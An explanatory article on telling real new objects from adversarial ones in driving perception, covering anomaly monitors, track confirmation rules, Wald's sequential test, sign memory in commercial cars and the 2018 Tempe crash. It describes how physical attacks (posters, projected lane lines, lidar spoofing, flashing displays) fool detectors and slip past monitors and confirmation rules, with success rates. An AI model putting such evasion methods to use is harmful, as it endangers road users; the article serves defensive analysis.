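# Telling real new objects from adversarial ones in machine perception

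## Why does a real stop sign look like an attack to a monitor?

Machine perception is the part of an automated system that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a stop sign ahead, a cyclist to the right or a van pulling out. Driving systems depend on it, but researchers have used printed posters, projected light and lasers to make such systems report objects that are not there or miss objects that are. One safeguard is a monitor, a separate process that checks the perception system's inputs or outputs and raises an alarm when they look wrong. This is difficult because real objects also appear on the road without warning.

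A car rounds a bend and clears a hedge that hid a stop sign. Its perception system reports no sign in one frame (a single camera image, one of perhaps ten or thirty a second) and a sign with high confidence in the next. A poster whose pattern the system mistakes for a stop sign can produce the same change in output when there is no real sign.

A genuine appearance is a real object entering the system's view. An appearing attack is a deliberate manipulation that makes the system report a false object, while a hiding attack makes it miss a real one. *NaturalAE* (2020) credits the names of both attacks to Zhao and colleagues. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) still uses them to sort the attacks it examines on commercial cars.

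### From the sensor to the brakes

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on driving vision, divides perception into four stages. First, sensors capture images, radar returns or lidar point clouds (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Software then filters, synchronises and sometimes merges these streams. Next, trained models find and classify objects. Finally, the system exports a list of objects with their positions, speeds and labels.

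The detector and the tracker are the components of the third stage that matter most here. The detector takes in sensor data and returns boxes, each with a class such as "stop sign" and a confidence between 0 and 1. The tracker links detections of one object across frames into a track, and a track confirmation rule determines when a new track counts as an object the vehicle should react to. Trackers also bridge short gaps, though according to Wang and colleagues they typically keep a detection for less than three seconds. The planner works from the resulting list. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how planning models choose a path and send commands for acceleration, braking and steering.

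A monitor sits beside this chain. Safety monitors in general observe a system's inputs, internal states and outputs, as well as its environment, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). In many other kinds of software, a monitor can check the true state against a rule. For perception, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* that the truth, meaning whether the object exists, is not available while the system runs. The monitor must therefore rely on indirect checks. It can compare the system's output with a second sensor, apply background knowledge such as the laws of motion, check whether results agree over time (temporal consistency), or inspect the activity inside the neural network.

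### How a monitor scores a frame

All of these checks set what is observed against something expected, and many monitors express the gap as an anomaly score, a number computed for each frame. The simplest version in the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues is the z-score. If some quantity inside the network normally has mean μ and standard deviation σ, a new value x scores

z = (x − μ) / σ.

When a quantity follows a bell curve, about 99.7% of its normal values fall within three standard deviations of the mean, so the monitor can flag anything outside that range. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) built a related hardware monitor that learns a normal range for each of eight quantities, including the average input value and the network's confidence in its top answer. It flags the frame when any of them leaves its range.

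Other monitors form a new expectation at every step. They use a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. The network condenses each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and predicts the next embedding from the current one and the vehicle's action. In *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026), which applies the method to outdoor robot data, the score is the squared error between the predicted embedding and the actual one:

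s = ‖predicted embedding − actual embedding‖².

Researchers call this number "surprise", and it measures how badly the monitor predicted the frame. A stop sign behind a hedge would raise it because no earlier frame contained the sign, so the monitor could not have predicted it. The poster would raise it for the same reason. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the frame is false.

Good evidence shows that manipulation produces a jump in surprise. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), surprise rose when the experimenters teleported an object to a random place in a simulated scene. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model's surprise score can pick out isolated attacked frames, but works poorly when the attacker keeps the deception consistent over time.

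Harmless events can also raise a monitor's score, sometimes about as much as impossible ones do. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compared the two over 100 matched events per task, in which an object either changed colour or jumped to a place that no action could have taken it. On one navigation task, the original model's response to the impossible jump was only 1.3 times its response to the colour change. A model with different training reached a ratio of 7.5 on that task, so better prediction can help a good deal, but the gains on the other two tasks were smaller, from 2.5 to 3.4 and from 1.9 to 3.0. In an example from *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), three models had a larger prediction error for a physically possible video than for its impossible twin, at the spot where the impossible event took place. The researchers suspect that ordinary motion in the possible video caused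 this, but say the idea needs testing. These results come from simple test scenes, and the second from a single pair of videos, so they don't show how often this would happen on roads. They do show that a high score doesn't prove something unnatural happened.

The detector's confidence doesn't separate real objects from false ones either. In the lidar experiments of *ATLAS* (2026), attackers injected points that made detectors report phantom objects. Across most models and injection methods, at least a quarter of the false detections had a confidence above 0.7.

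Some designs rely on normal scenes changing smoothly. *AD²* (2026) describes an attack detector trained on views from three cameras at two successive time steps, on the expectation that perception stays coherent between them in normal driving. That is surely right for most pairs of frames, but it fails when a truck moves off and uncovers a sign. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a study of driving models that explain their decisions in words, proposes a check that allows for such changes by treating an abrupt shift in the explanation as a sign of trouble if the scene has not changed correspondingly. But the system detects changes in the scene through the same perception that may be under attack, so a monitor needs some independent source of evidence to apply this condition.

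### A small car and a projector

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested how false road features affect a small robot car with one camera. A neural network used the lower half of each image to predict a target point on the road, and a simple controller converted that point into steering. In each of ten 13-second runs, the car drove normally for five seconds, then a projector cast false lane lines onto the road for the remaining eight.

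During the projector attack, steering deviated from its normal average by 0.274 on the car's own scale, compared with 0.018 in runs without an attack. Memory use and frame rate held steady and processing time fell slightly, so nothing else looked wrong. A heavy pixel-level attack in the same study raised processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by more than two-thirds. Much of that load arose because the car's own computer was generating the attack, so an attacker who prepared the images elsewhere would not cause it. A lighter pixel-level attack moved the steering by 0.272, almost the same amount as the projector did, so the cause cannot be identified from the size of the steering error.

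Nguyen and colleagues write that under projection "the model operates correctly on its input". The robot car followed the projected lines because it was designed to follow lines, so there was no malfunction for a monitor to detect. It is unclear how far this carries over to full-size cars, because the robot moved at one or two metres a second, had no lidar or radar to check the camera against, and ran without any defence. The controls were runs with no attack and runs with sham attacks. No run put real painted lines in the same position, so the claim that the model would have steered the same way for real lines is based on how the model works, not on a measured comparison.

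### Brief or lasting, real or false

If one frame isn't enough to distinguish a real object from a false one, the length of time the object stays may not be enough either, because both kinds can appear briefly or persist.

Both real and false objects can be either brief or lasting. *TRIM* (2026), which concerns objects that lidar detectors miss, gives the example of a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle. If a second vehicle stands just beyond the first, the pedestrian may be visible for only a few frames. A stop sign after a bend normally stays in view until the car reaches it. The survey by Gupta and Passerone describes electronic displays that show fake pedestrians or speed limits, and a display can switch such an image off after a fraction of a second. The projected lane lines were false but lasting, and so is a billboard with the kind of pattern that Ma, Wang and colleagues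 (2025) tested in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. The pattern looks like a logo or graffiti to a human driver, but the sign recognition systems of two commercial cars took it for a traffic sign in 97% of tests.

Engineers sometimes treat a lasting detection as a sign of a real object and sometimes as a sign of an attack. In tracking, they treat it as a sign of a real object. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives an example requirement that every object in a frame must still exist in the next two frames. This makes sense if false detections come from random errors, such as a glint or a patch of noise that the detector misreads once, because such errors seldom recur in the same place for several frames. But a poster causes the same error in frame after frame,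 so a false detection can last as well.

In attack detection, a lasting anomaly is a sign of attack. *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) states this most clearly, for several sensors that measure the same quantity, such as a robot's speed. Some detectors treated every bad reading as an attack, but sensors that are not under attack also fail now and then, as satellite positioning does in a tunnel. The paper's method therefore allows each sensor at most e faulty readings in any window of w, where a reading is faulty if it misses the true value by more than ε. A sensor that exceeds this limit is classed as attacked. With e = 1 and w = 3, one faulty reading is allowed, and a second within the same three rounds raises an alarm. Because the true value is unknown, the method compares sensors with each other. If two readings differ by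 more than the sum of their error bounds, at least one of the sensors must be faulty.

This reading assumes that harmless disturbances are short and that attackers need time. Park and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can pass for a transient fault by staying within the allowance, though it then does less damage, and they leave this case to future work. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), on industrial control systems, criticises the method for the same gap. The method can also make the opposite error, because a sensor that has simply broken also exceeds its allowance and so counts as attacked under the definition.

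The same logic applies to hiding attacks. *AdROD* (2026) describes a defence that tracks a stop sign from a distance and activates when the sign disappears for more than a set number of frames. A van pulling in front of the sign could hide it for just as long. *AdROD* acknowledges that when the defence fails to recover the sign, the cause may be either a successful attack or a false activation.

Put side by side, the two rules give these results for a newly reported object, if the anomaly lasts as long as the object does:

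| Case | Example | "Lasting means real" | "Lasting means attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and brief | Pedestrian glimpsed between parked vans | Ignores the object: wrong | No alarm: right |
| Real and lasting | Stop sign after a bend | Accepts the object: right | Alarm: wrong |
| False and brief | Fake pedestrian flashed on a display | Ignores the object: right | No alarm: wrong |
| False and lasting | Billboard pattern read as a sign | Accepts the object: wrong | Alarm: right |

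One rule is right in every row, but choosing between them requires knowing already whether the object is real.

An anomaly can end while the object that caused it is still in view. A world model takes each new frame into its context, so its anomaly score can fall again soon after the sign appears; *Two Actions from One State* treats this decline as a measure of recovery. A monitor that compares the scene with a fixed reference, such as a stored map that lacks the sign, keeps scoring high until the car has driven past. So the length of the anomaly depends on the monitor's design and not on whether the sign exists, unless a false object flickers or moves as no real object could. Adding up scores over time, as the cumulative sum test (CUSUM) does, therefore helps only where an attack keeps the score high and the appearance of a real object does not.

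### Why small error rates become large numbers

Genuine surprises are a routine part of driving. Gupta and Passerone sort "atomic road events", which are spontaneous, self-contained incidents, into three groups. The first consists of things the system must detect: a pedestrian activating a crossing signal, a jaywalker, an ambulance with its siren on. The second covers normal but spontaneous situations, such as lane changes, drifting out of lane, congestion, turn signals and a change in the weather. The third covers the unexpected, including construction zones, drivers who run red lights, sudden evasive manoeuvres and natural disasters. The survey does not report how often these events happen, and not all of them introduce a new object. Still, most of them could set off a monitor that alarms at sudden change.

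A calculation shows what follows. Its figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements. Suppose that a car meets 200 new objects an hour, that its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, and that an attack occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving. In those 10,000 hours the car meets 2,000,000 new objects, and the monitor raises

2,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000 false alarms

for a single attack. Even if the monitor catches that attack without fail, the chance that any given alarm is the real one is 1 in 20,001. From the driver's seat it would mean two false alarms an hour, for years, before a true one. If attacks were ten times as common there would still be 2,000 false alarms for each. To bring the number down to one, the monitor could wrongly flag only one new object in two million.

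An error rate of 1% is a fair assumption. Sateesan and Dushku call it strict and note that many published results assume much higher rates. At 1%, their own monitor largely failed to separate adversarial inputs from clean ones. They also apply the rate to every inference, while the example applies it only to new objects. At ten frames a second, 1% of frames is 360 false flags an hour.

Raising the alarm threshold would reduce these numbers, but the monitor would then miss every attack that causes a jump no larger than the one a real sign causes when it comes into view.

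## How many frames should it take to believe in a new object?

A driving system doesn't have to act on a new object in the first frame where it appears. Its track confirmation rule can treat the object as tentative and pass it to the planner only if the detector keeps finding it over the next few frames. The rule weighs frames in which the detector reports the object (hits) against frames in which it doesn't (misses).

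### Counting hits

The M-of-N rule confirms a track once the detector has found the object in at least M of N consecutive frames. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) uses it for radar with M = 3 and N = 4. The tracker starts a record at the first detection. If V is a detection and X is a miss, the sequences VVV, VVXV and VXVV confirm the track. After VXX or VVXX, the tracker clears the record, because even a detection in the next frame would make only two detections in four frames. After VXVX, it drops the older half and keeps VX, because the second detection could still start a sequence that confirms the track.

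Vehicle software uses several versions of this rule. An earlier release of the Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*, part of an open-source driving system, required three measurements before it treated a pedestrian, bicycle or motorbike track as confident. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes a racing car tracker with two thresholds. A tentative track becomes "accepted" when it has enough recent measurements and "confirmed" when it reaches a higher number, and the tracker outputs only confirmed tracks.

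To see how much such a rule filters out, suppose that the detector wrongly reports an object at some spot in 5% of frames, and that an error in one frame makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least three errors in five frames is then

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012.

The 10 and the 5 are the number of ways to place three or four errors among five frames. So about 0.1% of false candidates pass. The same sum for other values of M, and for a real object that the detector finds in 90% of frames, gives:

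| Hits required in 5 frames | False candidates that pass | Real objects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

Three hits is an attractive threshold. Requiring a third hit removes about 95% of the false candidates that remain after two and loses less than 1% of the real objects, while requiring a fourth loses another 7%.

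The 0.1% figure makes the rule look a little better than it is, because it applies to five frames picked in advance. In practice, a false hit opens the record, so two more in the next four frames are enough for acceptance, and about 1.4% of false candidates get through.

Trackers also use computing time on objects that never appear in their output. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this. In the trackers it covers, a new detection stays unconfirmed until the detector has found the object in a set number of consecutive frames, and a track is deleted only after its object has been missing for a set number of frames. The attackers projected patterns that filled the tracker with phantom objects. Few of these appeared in the output, but they delayed perception by an average of 2.5 seconds.

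### Weighing hits against misses

A rule that only counts detections discards information. Larsen, Rolfsjord and colleagues write in *BASE* (2023) that trackers using such rules typically ignore how consistent the detections were and how confident the detector was in them. A hit should count for more if the detector rarely errs, and a miss should count for more if it rarely misses objects.

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this weighing in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations of the frames so far: the object is real, or it is spurious, meaning that chance errors of the detector produced it. After each frame x, the test asks how probable that result would be under each explanation and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running score:

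Λₙ = Λₙ₋₁ + log [ P(xₙ | real) / P(xₙ | spurious) ].

The designer chooses two tolerable error rates in advance: α for accepting a spurious object and β for rejecting a real one. *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) gives the two thresholds that follow from them:

- accept the object when Λₙ reaches log [(1 − β) / α];
- reject it when Λₙ falls to log [β / (1 − α)].

Between the thresholds, the test waits for another frame.

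Take a detector that finds a real object in 90% of frames and reports a spurious one in 20%. Let α be 0.001 and β be 0.01. It is easier to follow the numbers without the logarithms, by multiplying ratios instead of adding scores:

- A hit multiplies the ratio by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5.
- A miss multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125.
- The test accepts at 0.99 / 0.001 = 990 and rejects at 0.01 / 0.999, or about 0.01.

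The ratio starts at 1 and reaches 410 after four straight hits, which isn't enough to confirm the object. A fifth hit raises it to 1,845 and confirms the object. At 10 frames a second, five frames take half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres. From the same start, three straight misses lower the ratio to 0.002, and the test drops the object.

A single miss undoes more than one hit. With one miss among the early frames, the object needs six hits, so the test confirms it at the seventh frame, after almost 10 metres. About 59% of real objects get five straight hits, and the test confirms about 86% by the seventh frame. The others take longer, and up to about 1% are never confirmed. The 3-of-5 rule would always give a result within half a second, but with this noisier detector it would accept 5.8% of spurious objects instead of 0.1%.

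Wald and his colleague Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer observations on average than this test. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (2025) recounts the result. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent of one another and that the designer knows the probabilities for both explanations, which are 90% and 20% in the example.

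Trackers adapt the test in different ways. Lecture notes from the Middle East Technical University in Ankara base the starting score on how often new objects appear relative to false alarms, but also describe starting from zero as common. In Larsen and colleagues' version, a hit raises the score more if the object is close to its predicted position, and less in places where false detections are common. The track stays unconfirmed until its ratio rises above one threshold, and the tracker discards it if the ratio falls below a lower one.

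Engineers who compare confirmation rules need to measure both errors and speed. *A Computationally Efficient Likelihood Approximation for Target Tracking in Time-Varying Multipath Channels* (2026) uses the share of runs in which the tracker confirms a target that is present, the share in which it confirms one that is absent, and the mean time to confirmation. The mean includes only runs that end in confirmation, so a strict rule that never confirms the hardest objects can look faster than it is. The mean is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of real objects confirmed.

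### From a score to a probability

Many trackers report the probability that the object behind a track exists, called an existence probability, instead of a score. The two are closely related, since the existence probability can be calculated by multiplying the initial odds that a new candidate is real by the ratio from Wald's test, then converting the resulting odds into a probability.

The number of frames needed depends heavily on the starting odds. If half of all new candidates are real, one hit in the example above raises the existence probability from 50% to 82%, and three hits raise it to 99%. If only one candidate in a hundred is real, three hits raise it to 48%, and five hits to 95%, which still leaves a one-in-twenty chance that nothing is there. A designer who assumes starting odds that are too high will read too much into a short run of hits.

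The tracker then makes a prediction and an update for each frame. The prediction lowers the probability a little, because the object may have left the scene since the last frame. The update uses the new detections, but it's often unclear which detection belongs to which track, for instance when two pedestrians walk side by side. *Pedestrian Tracking by Probabilistic Data Association and Correspondence Embeddings* (2019) handles this by considering the possible assignments of detections to tracks, including those in which the detector missed the object, and combining their probabilities.

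A miss should count against an object only if the detector would be expected to see it. *Framework for Network-Constrained Tracking of Cyclists and Pedestrians* (2022) therefore lowers an unobserved target's score less when the probability of failing to detect it is higher. A miss is strong evidence that the object has gone when the view is clear and the detector is good, but almost no evidence when a van blocks the view, since the detector would almost certainly miss the object even if it were still there.

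Trackers again confirm and delete objects using thresholds, this time on the existence probability. *Domain-Knowledge-Aided Airborne Ground Moving Targets Tracking* (2023) adds a grace period. When a confirmed target disappears, it becomes tentative again while the tracker predicts its position, and it is reconfirmed if it reappears in time with a high enough probability. In the current version of the Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*, developers can set, for each detection source, whether the tracker relies on that source's existence probabilities. By default, the tracker does not output tentative objects and has a track lifetime of one second.

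### Why these rules stop flicker and let a poster through

This arithmetic assumes that false detections are independent from one frame to the next. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception, shows how easily that assumption fails even without an attacker. When rain makes a system misjudge another car's position in several frames, the errors can be treated as independent, but when the car's reflective surface causes the error, it causes it again in the next frame because the surface is still there.

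Suppose, for illustration, that a detector errs in 5% of frames. If the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. If each error instead has a 95% chance of recurring in the next frame because its cause persists, the probability is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about one in 22. A rule that confirms an object after three detections in a row would then let through about 360 times as many false objects, even though the error rate per frame is the same. Trackers do confirm false objects of this kind, such as reflections in a mirror.

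An attacker can make a false detection last longer than a reflective bumper does, by choosing a cause that persists. Ma and colleagues, who made the logo-like patterns that two commercial cars detected as traffic signs, also measured how consistently such patterns work. They printed them as posters 60 centimetres wide, filmed them from 30 metres down to close range, and calculated the share of frames in which the recognition model reported the intended sign. For the false stop sign, that share was 85.4% in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. For a false speed limit sign, it was at least 96.6% in all three conditions.

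A false object that appears in 83% of frames, the average over all conditions, would pass the 3-of-5 rule about 96% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the random errors the rule was designed to stop. In Wald's test with the settings above, the score rises on average when the detector reports the object in more than about 58% of frames. The poster exceeds that rate in daylight. At night its average rate is below the threshold, but the researchers found that the loss was worst at long range, so the score could still rise as the car got closer.

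Attacks differ in the distance at which they start to work. The same poster fooled one detector, Faster R-CNN, in every frame from 30 metres away until the car reached it. It fooled another, YOLO v4, in 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres, and in at least 93% within 15. In a driving simulator, the poster made the car stop in all ten runs, while older attacks never did. The researchers attribute this difference to range. One of the older patterns worked only from about 15 metres, too late to change what the car did. A longer probation therefore has some value against weak posters, which fool the detector in only a few frames. But if a poster works from 30 metres, a car travelling at 50 km/h and processing 10 frames a second captures about 21 frames before reaching it, four times as many as the worked example needs.

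Replacing counts with existence probabilities doesn't solve the problem. *The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups* (2021) makes the typical assumption that false measurements scatter independently and evenly over the area where the tracker searches for its object. But a poster fixed to a wall stays exactly where the tracker predicts a stationary object should be, so its position counts as further evidence that the object exists.

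Wald's test loses its guarantee too. According to *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026), the two-threshold test is generally not optimal when observations are not independent under each explanation. A bigger problem is that the test compares "real" with "random error", and a poster is neither. "Real" fits the frames better, so the test favors it, and more frames only strengthen that result.

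### Cars that remember a sign

Some commercial cars need to see a sign only briefly to remember it for much longer. Wang and colleagues tested four production cars for a paper at NDSS 2025, a security conference. In three of the four, a sign shown for one to three seconds stayed in memory for up to 60 seconds, until the car had passed the sign's position.

They call this spatial memorization because the car drops the sign at a certain place, while an ordinary tracker would drop it after a set time.

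The finding came from trying to explain why hiding attacks rarely worked on commercial cars. Earlier papers had reported that hiding attacks designed on one recognition model would also work on others about half the time. When Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of attack and vehicle function on the cars, only two worked (6.7%). They tested on the roof of a parking structure, and each combination gave the same result in all three runs. The cars' memory could explain the low success rate. To hide a stop sign from a car that remembers it, an attacker has to keep the sign hidden during the whole approach, because one good view is enough for the car to store it.

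### What memory does for each kind of attack

The paper turns this into two formulas. Suppose that the car starts to see the sign at distance D, drives at speed v, and stores a sign once it has seen it for a time t. It covers v × t metres in that time, so the approach breaks into

n = D / (v × t)

segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign.

A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment. If it succeeds in segment i with probability hᵢ, and the segments are independent, its chance against the whole system is the product

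P(hiding) = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ.

An appearing attack needs only one segment. It fails only if it fails in all of them, so if it succeeds in segment i with probability aᵢ,

P(appearing) = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ).

With five segments and a 50% chance of success in each, the hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The appearing attack succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The appearing attack is therefore about thirty times as likely to succeed against the car, even though the two attacks are equally effective against the recognition model.

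Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to measured success rates over the last 30 metres, averaging over speeds from 25 to 35 miles an hour and values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. These settings give from about two to more than fifty segments. The results below are for the hiding and appearing attacks of one earlier study. "Known model" means the attacker designed the attack on the model under test, and "other models" is an average over six models the attacker had not used.

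| Attack | Success against the model alone | Success with memory included |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, known model | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Appearing, known model | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Hiding, other models | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Appearing, other models | 31.7% | 64.2% |

Against the known model alone, the hiding attack is three times as effective as the appearing attack, but with memory included it is only half as effective. Refining a poster also adds little once memory is included. One published improvement raised an appearing attack's success rate from 67.6% to 82.8% against the model alone, but only from 98.2% to 100% with memory.

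The formulas multiply probabilities, so they assume that segments are independent, the same assumption that a poster violates in track confirmation. All the segments share the same poster, camera and afternoon light. If an attack that works in half of all cases works either in every segment of an approach or in none, then both kinds of attack succeed 50% of the time and memory makes no difference. Real approaches probably lie somewhere in between, so 97% and 3% are the extremes of the range, and the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

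The four cars in that study faced only hiding attacks. The attacks' low success rate fits the hiding formula, which gives an average of 12.6% for three published attacks on unfamiliar models, though the cars' recognition models may also have been harder to fool. The appearing result is less well tested, since it comes from the formula and from measurements on research models.

Ma and colleagues later supplied some of the missing evidence. They drove two commercial cars past their posters ten times in each arrangement, with the poster ahead of the car or off to the side, and counted a success whenever the false sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen. After each run they moved the car away to clear its memory, so that one success wouldn't be counted several times. Their 97% success rate matches the figure in the five-segment example, but it doesn't confirm the formula, because nobody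 knows how often the cars' models recognised the poster in single frames. They also suggest that memory could turn their night-time figure of 47.8% into 100% at the level of the whole system, though they inferred this from the earlier study and did not test it on a car at night.

### What should a car see before it stores a sign?

Designers have good reasons to want this memory. A stop sign applies until the car reaches it, but the car may see the sign from 40 metres away and then spend a minute queuing behind a truck that blocks the view. Forgetting the sign after a second would be dangerous. Signs also stay in place, unlike pedestrians, so an old sighting remains informative. The low success of hiding attacks on real cars may well be a side benefit of this memory.

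A brief false detection that an ordinary tracker would drop within a second could stay in the car's memory for a minute. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence before storing a sign than before first reacting to it.

The easiest way to get more evidence is to wait for more frames. In the worked example of Wald's test, cutting the chance of accepting a spurious object from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises the requirement from five hits in a row to eight. That takes another 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres. The delay matters little for a sign visible from far off, but it may matter for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. The extra frames would filter out nearly all random flicker.

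Requiring more detections helps less against attacks, and it makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed. Suppose each attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in each of the same five segments. If the car stores a sign only after detecting it in at least two segments, the appearing attack's chance of success drops from 97% to 81%, but the hiding attack's chance rises from 3% to 19%. If the car requires three segments, both chances are 50%. The two add up to 100% whatever number the car requires, because a real sign that an attacker hides half the time produces the same pattern of detections as a false sign that works half the time.

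Most signs are not under attack, however, and a real sign that the car detects in 90% of segments would still pass a three-segment rule 99% of the time. A somewhat stricter rule therefore looks reasonable where false stops are the main worry, such as on fast roads. Designers should not justify it by citing the low success rate of hiding attacks on commercial cars, which may be low because those cars now store a sign after one good detection.

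Evidence of another kind would help more than requiring more frames. In *Extended Existence Probability Using Digital Maps for Object Verification*, Gies, Posselt and colleagues (2020) adjust the existence probability of a tracked road user according to nearby elements of a digital map, and report fewer false objects without losing real ones. A car could likewise store a stop sign quickly where the map shows one, or at least a junction. The cars that Wang and colleagues tested evidently didn't require map support, since they recognised signs that the researchers had put up for the day on the roof of a parking structure. The map shouldn't be decisive, because road crews put up temporary signs that no map lists, but a car could reasonably require stronger evidence for a stop sign in the middle of a motorway than for one at a crossroads.

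The car also needs a way to delete a sign from memory. Following the tracking rule for misses, it could leave the stored sign alone while something blocks the view, and lower the sign's existence probability when the camera has a clear view of the spot and detects nothing there. This would remove a false sign that a projector or roadside display showed for a second and then switched off, but not a poster, which the camera could still detect. It would also make a new hiding attack possible, because an attacker who prevents a real sign from being detected for long enough could make the car delete it. Requiring more misses to delete a sign than hits to store it would make this attack harder, but would also keep false signs in memory longer.

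The system also needs a rule for conflicting readings. If a poster on a real sign makes the car read 30 km/h at a distance and 80 up close, a system that keeps its first reading will settle on 30, while one that keeps its latest will settle on 80. Wang and colleagues point out that an attack on the first kind of system has to work in the farthest segment, and an attack on the second kind in the nearest. A car that notices the disagreement could withhold both readings until it has better evidence, which a plain count of hits does not allow.

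## What does waiting cost when the object is real?

Any rule that waits for more evidence also delays the reaction to real objects. A fatal crash in 2018 shows how much a delay can matter. On the evening of 18 March, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no attack, and the car's software reported no sensor failures. But Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed the car to hold back hard braking for one second, which was most of the time left before impact when the software registered the danger.

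### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the approach from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. She was about 107 metres ahead, and the car was travelling at 44 mph, or about 20 metres a second. From then on, the software kept changing its classification of her:

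| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
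| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. But whenever it reclassified the object, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. Without them it had no speed or direction, so it usually predicted the object would stay where it was. If an object stayed classified as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, the software predicted that it would follow its lane. It never predicted that she would walk across the road.

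At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as needing to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared or to change braking very abruptly. This triggered "action suppression", a one-second hold on braking during which the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over.

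The car covered about 19 metres in that second. It slowed slightly, but only to prepare for a planned right turn. Then, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel an instant before the collision, when the car was still doing 39 mph.

The NTSB attributed the crash to more than action suppression. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency about the automation. The other factors it listed were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

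### Lost history and a fixed wait

Discarding the pedestrian's history and delaying the brakes were separate faults, and they call for different remedies.

The lost history included the woman's lidar positions over the four seconds before the emergency. They would have shown her moving sideways across the road whether the software classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle. Keeping them might not have been enough, because the software also did not predict by default that pedestrians would cross away from crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing from someone's movement only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian.

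Action suppression was a fixed wait that applied only when there was little time to spare. At 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left, the car needed to brake at about 0.85 g to stop in time. That was above Uber's limit but within the 0.92 g that police found the car could manage on that road. A second later, with less than four metres left, it would have needed more than 4 g, far beyond any ordinary car. An object that requires hard braking before the wait requires even harder braking afterwards, unless it has moved out of the way.

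When the wait ended, Uber's software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact. For a real object that stayed in the car's path, hard braking therefore depended on the operator, and the car did not alert her until the wait was over.

The NTSB accepted that a short suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development, because such systems produce false alarms. It objected to combining the suppression with not softening unavoidable crashes, because together they removed protection the car needed.

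Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with a different design. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber shortened action suppression in steps before removing it, and let the car brake hard even if that would only make a crash less severe. It also left on Volvo's emergency braking, which it had previously disabled during automated driving.

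Another change let braking build from zero to the maximum in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. The car had less than 1.4 seconds left when it registered the emergency, so removing the wait alone would have helped less than it seems.

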